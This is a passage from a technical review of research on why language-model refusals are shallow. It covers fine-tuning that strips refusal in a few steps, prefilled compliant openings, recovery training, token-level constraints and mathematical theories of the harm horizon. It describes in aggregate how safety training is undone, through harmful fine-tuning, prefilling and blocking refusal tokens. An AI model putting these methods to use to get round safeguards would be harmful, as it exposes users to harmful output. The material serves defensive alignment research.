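They trace the pattern to the training data. People who write example refusals don't write ones that begin with half a harmful answer. In RLHF the model is scored on its own answers, and once these nearly always open with a refusal, training has almost no harmful openings to penalise. (The mathematical arguments for the same conclusion come in the next section.)

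### Fine-tuning, token by token

Qi and colleagues next fine-tuned the aligned Llama model on 100 harmful examples, in batches of 64. The harmfulness rate rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two steps, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six. Six steps amount to fewer than four passes through the data.

At the start of this run, the loss and gradient norm on the harmful answers were both highest at the first few tokens. Ham and colleagues gave gradient norms only for harmless data, so this result partly fills that gap. After a few steps, the model's predictions had also moved furthest from those of the original aligned model at the first few tokens, which is where safety training had changed them most.

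Qi and colleagues also found large early gradients when they fine-tuned the same model on two harmless tasks, writing database queries and summarising conversations. The chat model assigned a very high probability to opening a helpful answer with a pleasantry, but the training answers went straight to the point. Ten steps of fine-tuning raised the harmfulness rate to 13.6 percent for the first task and 22.1 percent for the second. More than 600 steps raised it only slightly further, to 14.9 and 25.5 percent. Qi and colleagues suggest that the large corrections to polite openings also affected refusal openings. If so, the model produces both kinds of opening partly through the same mechanism.

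### Teaching the model to recover

If refusal is shallow because of the training data, different data should deepen it. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. They trained the aligned Llama model to refuse immediately half the time, and after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer the other half. They mixed in harmless requests with the model's own earlier answers to preserve its other behaviour.

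| Harmful tokens already in the answer | Original aligned model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The model's general abilities barely changed, and its predictions on harmful answers now differed from the base model's well past the opening words. Qi and colleagues caution that KL divergence measures the size of a difference but not whether it makes the model safer, so the harmfulness rates are better evidence of safety.

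Recovery training protected the model much less against further fine-tuning. After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the recovery-trained model on the 100 harmful examples, 55.2 percent of its answers were harmful, compared with 88.9 percent for the original model. This is easy to explain on the gate account, under which the model had learned to refuse at many more points in an answer but still had its harmful abilities. For the removal account to be right, those 256 examples must have erased harmful abilities across 11 categories, and 100 others must have restored most of them.

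### Protecting the first five tokens

The second intervention leaves the aligned model alone and changes how later fine-tuning treats it. For each token, let $r_t$ be the probability the model now gives the target token divided by the probability the original aligned model gave it. Qi and colleagues' training objective multiplies the ordinary gradient at that token by a weight, which simplifies to

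$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + r_t^{\beta_t}}$$

The weight is 1 at the start of fine-tuning, when the two models are identical, and shrinks as the target token becomes more likely than it was then, at a rate set by the constant $\beta_t$. If fine-tuning has made a token ten times more likely, the weight is about 0.02 with $\beta_t = 2$, which nearly stops further learning at that token, and about 0.89 with $\beta_t = 0.1$, which hardly slows it.

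Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. They also tried using the same value at every position. The table gives Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples and, from separate runs, its accuracy after fine-tuning on GSM8K.

| Constraint during fine-tuning | Harmful answers | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
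| None | 88.9% | 41.7% |
| Weak at every token (0.1) | 86.2% | 39.4% |
| Moderate at every token (0.5) | 7.2% | 34.8% |
| Strong at every token (2) | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Stronger at the first five tokens, weak after | 4.6% | 37.4% |

The second and last rows differ only in how they treat the first five tokens. Guarding those tokens cut the rate from 86.2 to 4.6 percent, even though the model could still learn the rest of each harmful answer almost freely. In Gemma, the same objective cut the rate from 81.6 to 1.9 percent.

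The result depends on increasing the step size gradually over the first ten steps. Every weight begins at 1, so the first few steps are ordinary fine-tuning, and without the gradual increase the rate was 29.1 percent instead of 4.6 percent. The constraint also works only if whoever runs the training applies it, so it suits a company that fine-tunes models for customers but not a model that anyone can download.

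The experiment shows that keeping the openings intact is nearly enough to keep the model refusing, but it doesn't show that the model learned nothing harmful. The harmfulness rate counts only answers the model starts itself, so it doesn't measure what a model that still opens with "I cannot" would write after a different opening. The constraint limits the model's output at five positions but doesn't hold any weights fixed, so training may change any weight in the network to satisfy it.

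### Studies of safety tokens

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) later examined which words matter, as well as which positions. It compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its base model on safe answers to harmful questions, and defined "safety tokens" as the 50 tokens whose probability increased most, on average, in the aligned model. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "provide" and "assistant", but also the comma and "or".

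They then changed the logits of these tokens at every step of generation. With no change, 33.5 percent of answers to harmful requests were harmful. Adding 5 to each safety token's logit, which multiplies its odds relative to other tokens by about 150, cut this to 0.5 percent. Blocking the 50 safety tokens raised it to 41.5 percent. Making the same two changes to 50 random tokens gave 35.0 and 34.0 percent.

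The fall to 0.5 percent is less impressive than it sounds. A model pushed that hard towards "I", "cannot" and commas at every step may be unable to write a useful answer to anything. Random tokens are a weak control too, since most tokens in a large vocabulary are rare and altering them hardly affects the text. Common words that had nothing to do with refusal would have made a better one. The blocking result is more informative, and it counts against a very small switch: with "I" and "cannot" unavailable, most answers were still not harmful. (Wang and colleagues name the model in this test as Qwen2.5-7B, which is their name for the base model, so it may say less about safety training than they conclude.)

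Fine-tuning experiments give somewhat better support. When Wang and colleagues trained the aligned model on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples, its safety and its confidence in the safety tokens both fell during training. A penalty that held this confidence near its original level kept harmful answers to 5.75 to 9.27 percent on one benchmark and 13.5 to 29.5 percent on a harder one, with little loss on the user's task. The penalty applies at every position, so its success supports the idea that certain words matter but doesn't show that the first few positions are special.

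### A small stored change, or answers that branch early?

There is a simpler explanation for this early concentration. Refusals and compliant answers diverge in their first words, and after that each mostly continues as it began. Any training that made a model favor one over the other would then show up at the start, however the model stored what it learned.

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), Lyu, Cai and colleagues tested the premise on base models. For 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, they measured the probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each next token. For both kinds of answer, the probability was much lower at the first few positions, then rose sharply and stayed around 0.5. That is far from certainty, but high for open-ended text, where many wordings are possible.

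Qi and colleagues cite earlier work by Lin and colleagues, who found that even in settings unrelated to harmful requests, chat models diverge less from their base models as an answer gets longer. An early peak in KL divergence is therefore not specific to refusal.

These models apply the same weights at every token position, so refusal can't be stored "in the first five tokens". A change to a handful of weights could produce the early peak, but so could slight changes to all of them, if their effects mattered mainly at the start of an answer. Token-position experiments therefore don't settle whether refusal is localised in a small part of the network.

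The other two claims of the gate account, retention and easy release, fit this evidence better. Early branching presupposes retention, because an aligned model can continue a harmful answer only if it is still able to produce one. Early branching also helps explain easy release, because if the opening largely determines the rest of the answer, a few training steps that change the opening can change the whole answer.

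### Reasoning models

If early concentration reflects where answers branch, it should move when the branching point moves. Researchers can test this on reasoning models, which write a chain of reasoning before the answer, so the first words of the answer are no longer the first words the model produces.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) generated five chains of reasoning for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, and five answers from each chain. In all four models they studied, answers from the same chain agreed with each other much more than answers that shared only the prompt, so the prompt alone did not always determine whether the model would refuse.

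To find where the outcome was settled, the researchers picked prompts on which different chains of reasoning led to different outcomes, then restarted the reasoning after each sentence. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined the outcome. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was settled more gradually. This difference may arise because GPT-OSS-20B was explicitly trained to reason about safety rules, while no such training is documented for the Llama version.

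*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found less room for deliberation about whether to refuse. A simple classifier trained on four models' internal activity at the first token of reasoning predicted with 76 to 88 percent balanced accuracy whether the final answer would be a refusal. A classifier given only the token itself did little better than chance. The researchers also cut the reasoning off at various points and sampled eight answers from each. After the first fifth of the reasoning, disagreement among these answers was already below 0.2, on a scale where an even split between refusing and complying scores 1 and a 95 to 5 split scores 0.19.

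The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Yamaguchi and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence results come from prompts chosen because the reasoning made a difference, whereas Ri and colleagues averaged over thousands of prompts, many of them presumably clear-cut. An early signal isn't quite an early decision, either. It may partly register how harmful the request looks, which would predict refusal even if the reasoning did real work. Still, switching the reasoning off altogether left the usual outcome unchanged for 70 to 97 percent of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. (A late drop in the refusal signal, which *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes, belongs with the evidence from inside the network.)

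KL measurements on reasoning models vary with the training method. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports that divergence stays low or falls steadily along the reasoning in models trained with two existing safety methods, STAR-1 and SafeChain, but is higher and sustained in models trained with its own method. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, also found sustained divergence on safety data after their training, and little on general data. Part of this may be because their method first teaches the model a fixed routine of assessing the request, identifying and justifying the concern, refusing and redirecting. A model that follows a new routine will differ from its base model throughout.

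In the clearest test, *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then an explicit decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply. It compared each model with its version before this training, under the same instructions. The divergence between the two had moved to the new point where the answer branches into complying or refusing. It was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply.

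When Ma and colleagues overwrote the written decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match. Forcing a decision to refuse produced a safe reply every time, even before training. This matches the refusal-opening result from the Llama-2 and Gemma base models, but at a different place in the text. Training also made the replies themselves somewhat more robust, so the decision wasn't the only thing that changed. But in one run, Ma and colleagues applied the training signal only to the tokens up to the decision, and the model still learned to resist harmful requests, though it also refused harmless ones more often.

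## Mathematical explanations of why safety training reaches only early tokens

In the models that Ma and colleagues trained, safety training had its largest effect around the written decision to comply or refuse, well past the first token. This suggests that training acts wherever an answer becomes harmful or safe, and that in ordinary answers this happens within the first few words. Young formalizes the idea for RLHF, in which training adjusts the model according to the scores of the answers it writes. In Young's analysis, the training signal is zero beyond the harm horizon. This effect is separate from saturation in jailbroken models. Young's argument is mathematical and includes no experiments, so its value depends on how well its assumptions match real training.

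### Dividing harm among the tokens

Young assumes that every complete answer $y$ has a harm score between 0 and 1, and that training minimises

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y)] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{\text{base}})$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily harm counts against staying close to the base model. The score applies to a whole answer, but the model chooses one token at a time, so Young tracks the harm to be expected given the tokens so far:

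$$h_t = \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y) \mid y_1, \dots, y_t]$$

This average covers all the ways the current model might finish the answer. Before the first token it is the model's overall expected harm, $h_0$, and after the last token it is the actual score. The change at each token is $\Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$. On average this change is zero, because $h_{t-1}$ already takes account of every token the model might choose next. (A sequence with this property is called a martingale. A gambler's winnings in a fair game are the usual example.)

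It follows that the changes at different tokens are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the final score. Young calls the variance at one token its harm information:

$$I_t = \mathbb{E}[\Delta_t^2], \qquad \sum_t I_t = \mathrm{Var}(\text{Harm})$$

In a simple example with two-token answers, the first token determines whether the model complies or refuses, with a probability of 0.5 each. A refusal is never harmful, while a complying answer is harmful 80 percent of the time, depending on the second token. The expected harm at the start is 0.4, and the variance of the score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The first token changes the expected harm from 0.4 to either 0.8 or 0, a change of 0.4 either way, so its harm information is 0.4² = 0.16. The second token matters only in the half of cases where the model complied. The variance there is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the second token's harm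 information is 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08. It would be zero if complying always led to harm.

### From harm information to the gradient

Young then derives the gradient of the expected harm:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The second quantity in the covariance is the weight change that would make the chosen token more likely. The covariance is large if the weight changes for tokens that lead to more harm differ from those for tokens that lead to less. If every possible token at a position leaves the expected harm the same, $h_t$ is constant there and the covariance is zero.

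The derivation starts from the standard identity that the gradient of expected harm is the average of the harm score times $\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y)$. Young writes the score as its average plus the changes $\Delta_1, \Delta_2, \dots$ and shows that only $\Delta_t$ affects token $t$'s contribution to the gradient. Earlier changes drop out because they are already fixed when the model picks token $t$, and the gradient of that token's log-probability averages to zero over the possible picks. Later changes drop out because they average to zero whichever token the model picks.

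This cancellation holds only on average. Training on a single harmful answer with a bad score still lowers the probability of every token in it, including those that had no bearing on the harm. With finitely many samples, training therefore shifts the probabilities of later tokens in random directions.

Suppose the model in the two-token example has one adjustable logit for complying and another for making a complying answer harmful. The table shows the gradient on each logit for three starting models, all of which comply half the time. The last column comes from running plain gradient descent on expected harm, without the KL penalty, until the model complies only 1 percent of the time.

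| Complying answers harmful at the start | Harm information, token one | Harm information, token two | Gradient, token one | Gradient, token two | Complying answers harmful after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 33% |
| 99% | 0.245 | 0.005 | 0.248 | 0.005 | 98.9% |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 100% |

All three trained models refuse equally often. The first also gives much safer answers when it does comply, because its second token was uncertain enough for training to change. In the other two, training changed almost nothing beyond the opening, as the gate account describes.

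### The horizon and the square-root bound

The harm horizon is the smallest $k$ for which the first $k$ tokens determine the harm score. Young proves that the first $k$ tokens determine the score if and only if harm information is zero at every later token, and that those later tokens then contribute nothing to the gradient. In the last row of the table, the horizon is one token.

For less clear-cut cases, Young bounds the gradient contribution $G_t$ of a token by

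$$\lVert G_t \rVert \le \sqrt{\bar F\, I_t}$$

where $\bar F$ is an upper limit on how strongly the token's log-probability responds to the weights. In the 80 percent example the bound gives 0.20 for the first token, which is exact, and 0.11 for the second, whose true gradient is 0.08. Because of the square root, a token with a hundredth of the harm information may still have a tenth of the gradient, so the signal can fade more slowly than the harm information does. The bound is also only a ceiling. A token that decides everything will have a small gradient if the output barely responds to the weights, as in the flat models that Nguyen and colleagues built.

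Young also derives how far training should move the model at each position. For small $\lambda$, the KL divergence at a token is at most proportional to $\lambda^2 I_t$, and Young uses this to explain the early peak that Qi and colleagues measured. But Young's figure averages over the answers the trained model writes, most of which may be refusals, while Qi and colleagues measured divergence along harmful answers only. In the 80 percent example, the best possible model under Young's objective has an average divergence of about $0.08\lambda^2$ at the first token and $0.04\lambda^2$ at the second. Among answers that have already complied, the divergence at the second token is also $0.08\lambda^2$, so a measurement along harmful answers would show no decline. The early peak follows from the theory only if compliance almost always leads to harm.

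### Why the horizon can move

The horizon varies with the model, even for the same request, because $h_t$ depends on how the current model would continue. After the words "Sure, here is", a harmful answer is almost certain if the model never switches to refusing partway through, but much less certain if it often does. For instance, after Qi and colleagues trained a model to recover in this way, the first few tokens of a harmful answer rarely led to harm. Even before that training, five such tokens led to harm less than half the time, though an average over many requests could hide some on which the model always continues and others on which it never does.

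This dependence makes shallowness self-sustaining, because training can reward recovery from a compliant opening only if the model sometimes recovers. Young points out that a reward model trained on limited data may also have a horizon, for example if it scores answers mainly by their openings.

An exact horizon, beyond which tokens carry no information about harm and the gradient is zero, requires an odd condition. Softmax gives every token some probability, so a model could in principle follow any opening with a refusal. For the horizon to fall after the opening, that refusal would have to leave the harm score unchanged, and then there would be no reason to want it. If late refusals do reduce harm, the later tokens carry some harm information, and the gradient there is small instead of zero. Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment however well they are optimised.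 The realistic case supports the weaker conclusion that they would produce it very slowly, and that the signal would mostly disappear once the model had learned to refuse at the start.

### A penalty for failing to recover

Young's remedy is to add a term to the objective that applies at every position. Let $R$ be a set of recovery tokens, such as "Sorry", that suggest the model is turning back. Training shows the model harmful openings from some collection $Q$ and penalises it at each position $t$ by

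$$\mu\,\gamma^{\,t-1}\,\big(1 - P_\theta(y_t \in R \mid y_{<t})\big)$$

The constant $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\gamma$, which is at most 1, lets it weaken with depth. Beyond the horizon, the best response has a simple form. If the base model gives the recovery tokens a total probability $p_0$, the trained model gives them

$$p^* = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \beta\right), \qquad \beta = \mu\gamma^{\,t-1}$$

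where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts log-odds back to a probability. The penalty adds $\beta$ to the log-odds of recovery. The cost is a KL divergence from the base model of $\beta p^* - \log(1 - p_0 + p_0 e^{\beta})$ at that position.

| Base model's recovery probability | Shift in log-odds | New recovery probability | KL cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 17% | 0.33 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 50% | 1.61 |
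| 0.0001% | 13.8 | 50% | 6.21 |

If the base model would almost never recover, making it do so takes a much larger penalty and a larger departure from its usual predictions. Discounting quickly weakens the penalty's effect at later tokens. With $\mu = 5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the shift at the twentieth token is only about 0.7, which raises a recovery probability of 1 percent to 1.9 percent. Without discounting, a large enough $\mu$ protects every position, but the total KL divergence grows with the length of the answer.

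Young presents this as a tradeoff between depth and general ability. The tradeoff may be milder in practice, because the penalty averages over the openings in $Q$ while the KL term averages over what the model itself writes. An opening a hundred times more common in $Q$ than in the model's own answers has its $\beta$ multiplied by a hundred. Changing what follows openings that the model hardly ever writes therefore adds little to the KL term, which fits Qi and colleagues' finding that recovery training barely affected general abilities.

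A greater weakness is that a model can produce a recovery token without recovering. It could satisfy the penalty by writing "I" as the start of "I suggest starting with". The penalty also rewards a refusal at any point, and Young acknowledges that stopping partway may sometimes be worse than finishing with added context.

### Shared weights and an untested prediction

The simplest version of the theory treats each position as if it had its own weights. Transformers share weights across positions, a case Young works out in an appendix. Gradients from earlier positions then change the shared weights, so late tokens can differ from the base model's even where harm information is zero.

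Young calls such late changes incidental and proves that they are uncorrelated with harm, because expected harm is constant beyond the horizon and a constant is uncorrelated with anything. From this Young predicts that aligned models will diverge from their base models late in an answer but will be no more likely to recover from a harmful opening. The prediction doesn't quite follow, because recovery tokens beyond the horizon are also uncorrelated with harm by the same definition, and the proof leaves open whether shared weights make them more common. Training a model to say "I cannot" at the start could well make it more likely to say so later.

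The prediction is still worth testing. A test would measure the KL divergence between an aligned model and its base model, and each model's probability of recovery, at several positions along harmful answers. If divergence were high at late positions but the aligned model recovered no more often than the base model, the result would support Young and mean that KL alone is poor evidence of deep alignment.

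No published study seems to have made exactly this comparison. The closest is *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026), which defines recovery probability as the chance that the finished answer refuses the request, given a particular compliant opening. This definition avoids the problem of the stray "I". The paper also proves that if $K$ is the KL divergence between two models' complete continuations of an opening, their recovery probabilities differ by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$.

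Akhondzadeh and colleagues use the bound to compare a model under attack with a safer copy of itself, but it applies equally to an aligned model and its base model. If those two diverged little enough on late tokens, the bound would guarantee that safety training had added almost no recovery. The divergence has to be very small because $K$ is a sum over all the remaining tokens. A divergence of 0.01 per token over 200 tokens gives $K = 2$, which makes the bound 1, so it rules nothing out. A KL curve that looks flat and low on a graph may therefore be consistent with a large difference in recovery.

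Akhondzadeh and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. One was trained with distributional adversarial training (DAT), an existing method that uses disguised harmful requests, rewarding a fixed refusal and penalising the words of a harmful answer. The other was trained with their own self-distillation method, in which the model answers a disguised request while a frozen copy, shown the plain request, supplies the target probabilities for every token of that answer. Both versions almost always refused when they wrote their answers from the start. The researchers then supplied openings taken from 59 compliant answers and sampled eight continuations of each. The DAT model's direct refusals had disappeared by the time the openings reached eight tokens. The self-distilled model still refused in a substantial share of cases and did better at every opening length, though its lead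 narrowed as the openings grew longer.

DAT nevertheless changed its model's predictions on harmful answers far more than self-distillation did. Over the first 16 tokens of compliant answers, it lowered the average log-probability per token by 105.8, against 0.83 for self-distillation. The larger change came with less recovery, as one would expect if Young is right that the size of a change doesn't determine its value for safety. But the change did affect behavior. After a compliant opening, the DAT model mostly stopped or repeated meaningless text, and it complied in only a minority of cases. Both models were trained from the same aligned model, so the comparison doesn't show what ordinary safety training adds to a base model. The self-distilled model also complied with only 31 percent of a set of harmless prompts, compared with 50 percent for DAT and 84 percent for the original model.

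### Autoregressive consistency

Lyu and colleagues explain shallow alignment without mentioning harm. They start from autoregressive consistency, their term for a model's tendency to continue an answer as it began. Formally, this means that for any small $\epsilon$ there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model gives every next token of the training answers a probability above $1 - \epsilon$. When one token has nearly all the probability, small changes in the logits hardly alter the probabilities. Lyu and colleagues show that the gradient of the late probabilities with respect to the weights is then smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ bounds how strongly the logits respond to the weights. They apply this argument to supervised fine-tuning and DPO, one training step at a time, and conclude that both barely change the late tokens' probabilities.

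This is saturation, as in the jailbroken models, but here the base model already fits the later words of a refusal before safety training begins. For the loss itself, the error formula from the section on gradients gives a tighter limit than the one Lyu and colleagues derive. The error vector at a token has length at most $\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon$, so with $\epsilon = 0.01$ a late token's gradient is at most $0.014C$, about a tenth of their limit.

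Real models are much less certain than Lyu and colleagues assume. The probabilities they measured for late tokens were around 0.5, which they describe as a soft version of their assumption. If $\epsilon$ is 0.5, their limit becomes $C$, which any model satisfies. The average probably mixes many near-certain tokens, which would have tiny gradients, with some tokens where several choices are plausible. But a few hundred moderately uncertain tokens could together produce more gradient than five surprising ones at the start.

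The multi-step theorem also holds only if the weights move a short distance in total. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and a permitted change of 0.1 in the late probabilities, the gap between any two late logits can change by less than 0.5. If early logits respond to the weights about as strongly, the gaps between them can't change by more than that either. In the earlier example, going from near-certain compliance to near-certain refusal took a shift of 9.2. The theorem therefore covers only training that is too light to create refusal, unless early logits are far more sensitive than late ones.

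For supervised training on refusals, Qi and colleagues gave the simpler explanation that the examples never include a refusal after a compliant opening. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that two models can have the same training loss even if one always recovers from such an opening and the other never does. If the models themselves write that opening one time in a thousand, their overall refusal rates differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. The proof allows predictions in different contexts to vary independently, which shared weights prevent. It therefore shows that the loss doesn't determine whether a model recovers, but not whether a real network would.

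DPO lowers the probability of the particular words in harmful answers, but this doesn't necessarily teach the model to switch to a refusal after starting such an answer. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove a similar result for DAT, where the model can satisfy a penalty on one harmful token equally well by switching to a refusal or to a different harmful phrasing.

Independent evidence supports the premise that models tend to continue as they began. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) compares aligned models with base models and attributes the effect of a compliant opening to this general tendency rather than to the bypassing of a safety-specific mechanism. This explanation fits retention and easy release reasonably well, but it weakens the case that refusal is a separate component that can be turned on or off independently.

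### Incomplete learning and base-favored tokens

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, argue that the training signal weakens at later positions in an answer, so safety training properly changes the model's predictions for early tokens but only partly changes those for later ones. They give two reasons. Later tokens depend on longer contexts, which dilutes their gradients, and early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive gradients from many terms of the loss.

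Neither reason is convincing for a transformer. The loss at token 200 acts directly on the prediction at token 200, and its gradient passes back through the same number of layers as the loss at token 1. The network's processing of early tokens does receive gradients from later losses, but because the weights are shared, those gradients also train the later predictions. If position alone weakened learning, pretraining should leave models worse at predicting late tokens. But Lyu and colleagues found that probabilities rise after the first few positions. Bach and colleagues define the gradient size at each position, but they support the claim by comparing token probabilities, not by measuring gradients.

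Bach and colleagues based those comparisons on what they call base-favored tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. They counted more of these tokens in harmful contexts than in harmless ones, 45 versus 30 at the first few positions and 35 versus 25 from about the fifteenth token on. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. The researchers interpreted them as places where safety training had not finished.

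The definition of base-favored tokens doesn't support reading them as a sign of unfinished learning. Probabilities add up to 1 in both models, so any two models that differ will have base-favored tokens. A token such as "Sure" is base-favored when safety training has successfully suppressed it. If these tokens were a sign of unfinished learning, they should have become rarer when Bach and colleagues applied their remedy. They became more frequent, which Bach and colleagues cite as a sign that the remedy worked. The counts also compare Llama-3.1-8B with an aligned model from the earlier Llama 3 release, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with safety.

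Bach and colleagues tested a remedy that exaggerates whatever alignment changed. At each step of generation, they compared the logits of the base and aligned models and penalised every token the base model scored higher, in proportion to the difference. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the first four tokens of a compliant answer supplied. The harmfulness rate fell from 47.5 to 0.2 percent, while scores on most ability benchmarks moved by a point or two. The divergence from the base model, which normally fell from about 1.8 to 0.5 over the course of the answer, now fell from about 10 to 6.

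Higher divergence is expected because the method works by pushing the model away from its base. The fall in harmful answers counts against Young's prediction, because exaggerating the late differences between the two models should not have produced safe answers if those differences had no bearing on recovery. However, four tokens may still lie within the horizon. A divergence of 10 per token is also very large, so some of the safe answers may have been broken text like the DAT model's. Most ability benchmarks would not detect this because they are multiple choice.

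Bach and colleagues then trained the same effect into the weights, using 330 harmful pairs and a set of mathematics problems. With longer compliant openings supplied, the results varied between models:

| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% |

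The improvement doesn't show why safety training was shallow in the first place. Training that changes what follows a compliant opening should help whether the signal was missing because earlier tokens had already determined the harm, because the model was confident, or because the data contained no such openings. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qi and colleagues' recovery training did nearly as well, with 0.8 percent.

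### Telling the explanations apart

All three accounts imply that ordinary safety training changes little about how a model behaves after a compliant opening, and that changing this behaviour requires training aimed at later tokens. They give different reasons for the weak training signal and describe different kinds of training.

| Explanation | Training it describes | Why late tokens change little | What would make them change more |
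|---|---|---|---|
| Harm horizon | Scoring the model's own answers | Earlier tokens have settled the harm | A late choice that affects harm |
| Autoregressive consistency | Imitating refusals, and DPO | The model already predicts them | Late wording that the base model finds unlikely |
| Incomplete learning | Any token-by-token training | They come late | Extra training aimed at late positions |

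The harm horizon and autoregressive consistency explanations could both be right, each for its own kind of training. They differ most clearly at a late token where the harm is already determined but the wording is not, such as a choice between "First" and "To begin". Supervised training pushes the model towards whichever word the example uses, while under RLHF the average gradient at that token should be zero. Comparing per-token gradients under the two methods, on the same model and the same answers, would test this.

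Another test would vary how predictable the training refusals are. One could train two copies of a base model on refusals with identical openings, continuing one set in the model's own words and the other in unusual but equally safe wording. Autoregressive consistency implies larger changes at late tokens in the second copy. The *Index SLM Technical Report* supports this prediction, as it describes forgetting caused by human-written refusals to which the model assigned low probability. However, these changes would appear after refusal openings and might not help the model recover after compliant ones.

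Moving the decision later tests the role of position itself, and Ma and colleagues have come closest to doing this. In one version of their training, the reward depends only on whether the written decision matches the known nature of the conversation and whether some reply follows. The decision determines this reward almost by construction, so Young's theory puts the horizon there. Divergence peaked near the decision and faded during the reply, as the theory predicts. This pattern is hard to explain if signals simply weaken from the first token on. It doesn't rule out autoregressive consistency, because the decision may also have been where the model's next token was most uncertain. Separating the two explanations would require a format in which the model makes an equally uncertain but harmless choice just before the decision, such as which of two headings to use. Young's theory predicts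 no training signal at that choice.

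## Fine-tuning experiments: how fast refusal is lost and restored

If ordinary safety training changes little beyond the decision to refuse, a small amount of further training should undo it. Qi and colleagues undid it in Llama-2-7B-Chat with only six training steps on harmful examples. By itself, though, this fast loss is weak evidence for a gate, because brief training can also destroy a skill that took a long time to learn.

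The recovery of refusal is more informative than its loss. If further training had destroyed whatever a model uses to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, training on a handful of example refusals could hardly rebuild it, so the model would keep complying or start refusing everything. If the model again refuses harmful requests of all kinds and still answers ordinary ones, it must have kept the means of telling them apart. To judge whether loss or recovery is fast, we need to compare it with how much training a model needs to learn something of similar size for the first time.

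If a model quickly starts giving harmful answers again, it had probably kept the ability to write them, which is what the gate account means by retention. A quick return of refusals instead shows that the model had kept the ability to recognise what to refuse.

### Restoring refusal with ten examples, or one

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, removed and then restored refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat, training for ten passes on ten examples each time. The first ten examples cast the model as an obedient agent, and its refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 100 percent to 0. The second ten were harmful instructions paired with refusals that the original model had written, and the refusal rate rose to about 99 percent.

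Training on harmless data can also start this cycle of losing and restoring refusal. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. The harmfulness rate on HEx-PHI rose from 6.2 to 75.4 percent. In a version of the model with extra safety training on 256 examples, it rose from 0 to 85.7 percent. Ten safety examples brought the rate back to 0, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000 harmless examples.

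Guo and colleagues also started the model's answers with "I'm sorry", without any retraining, and the 85.7 percent fell to 34.9 percent. They take this as a sign that the safety training survived, but the evidence is weak, because similar openings made base models, which had no safety training, refuse in Qi and colleagues' experiments.

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained for ten steps on a single example, a refusal to answer a general question about bypassing security checks. The table gives harmfulness rates on HEx-PHI.

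| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

All three models trained on the same refusal, yet each returned close to its own earlier rate. This suggests that the example reactivated whatever each model had before, since teaching refusal afresh would be unlikely to reproduce those separate rates. The effect also extended across topics. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, training on one refusal about child abuse content reduced harmful answers across all categories from 95.2 to 3.3 percent, although one about malware reduced them only to 16.4 percent.

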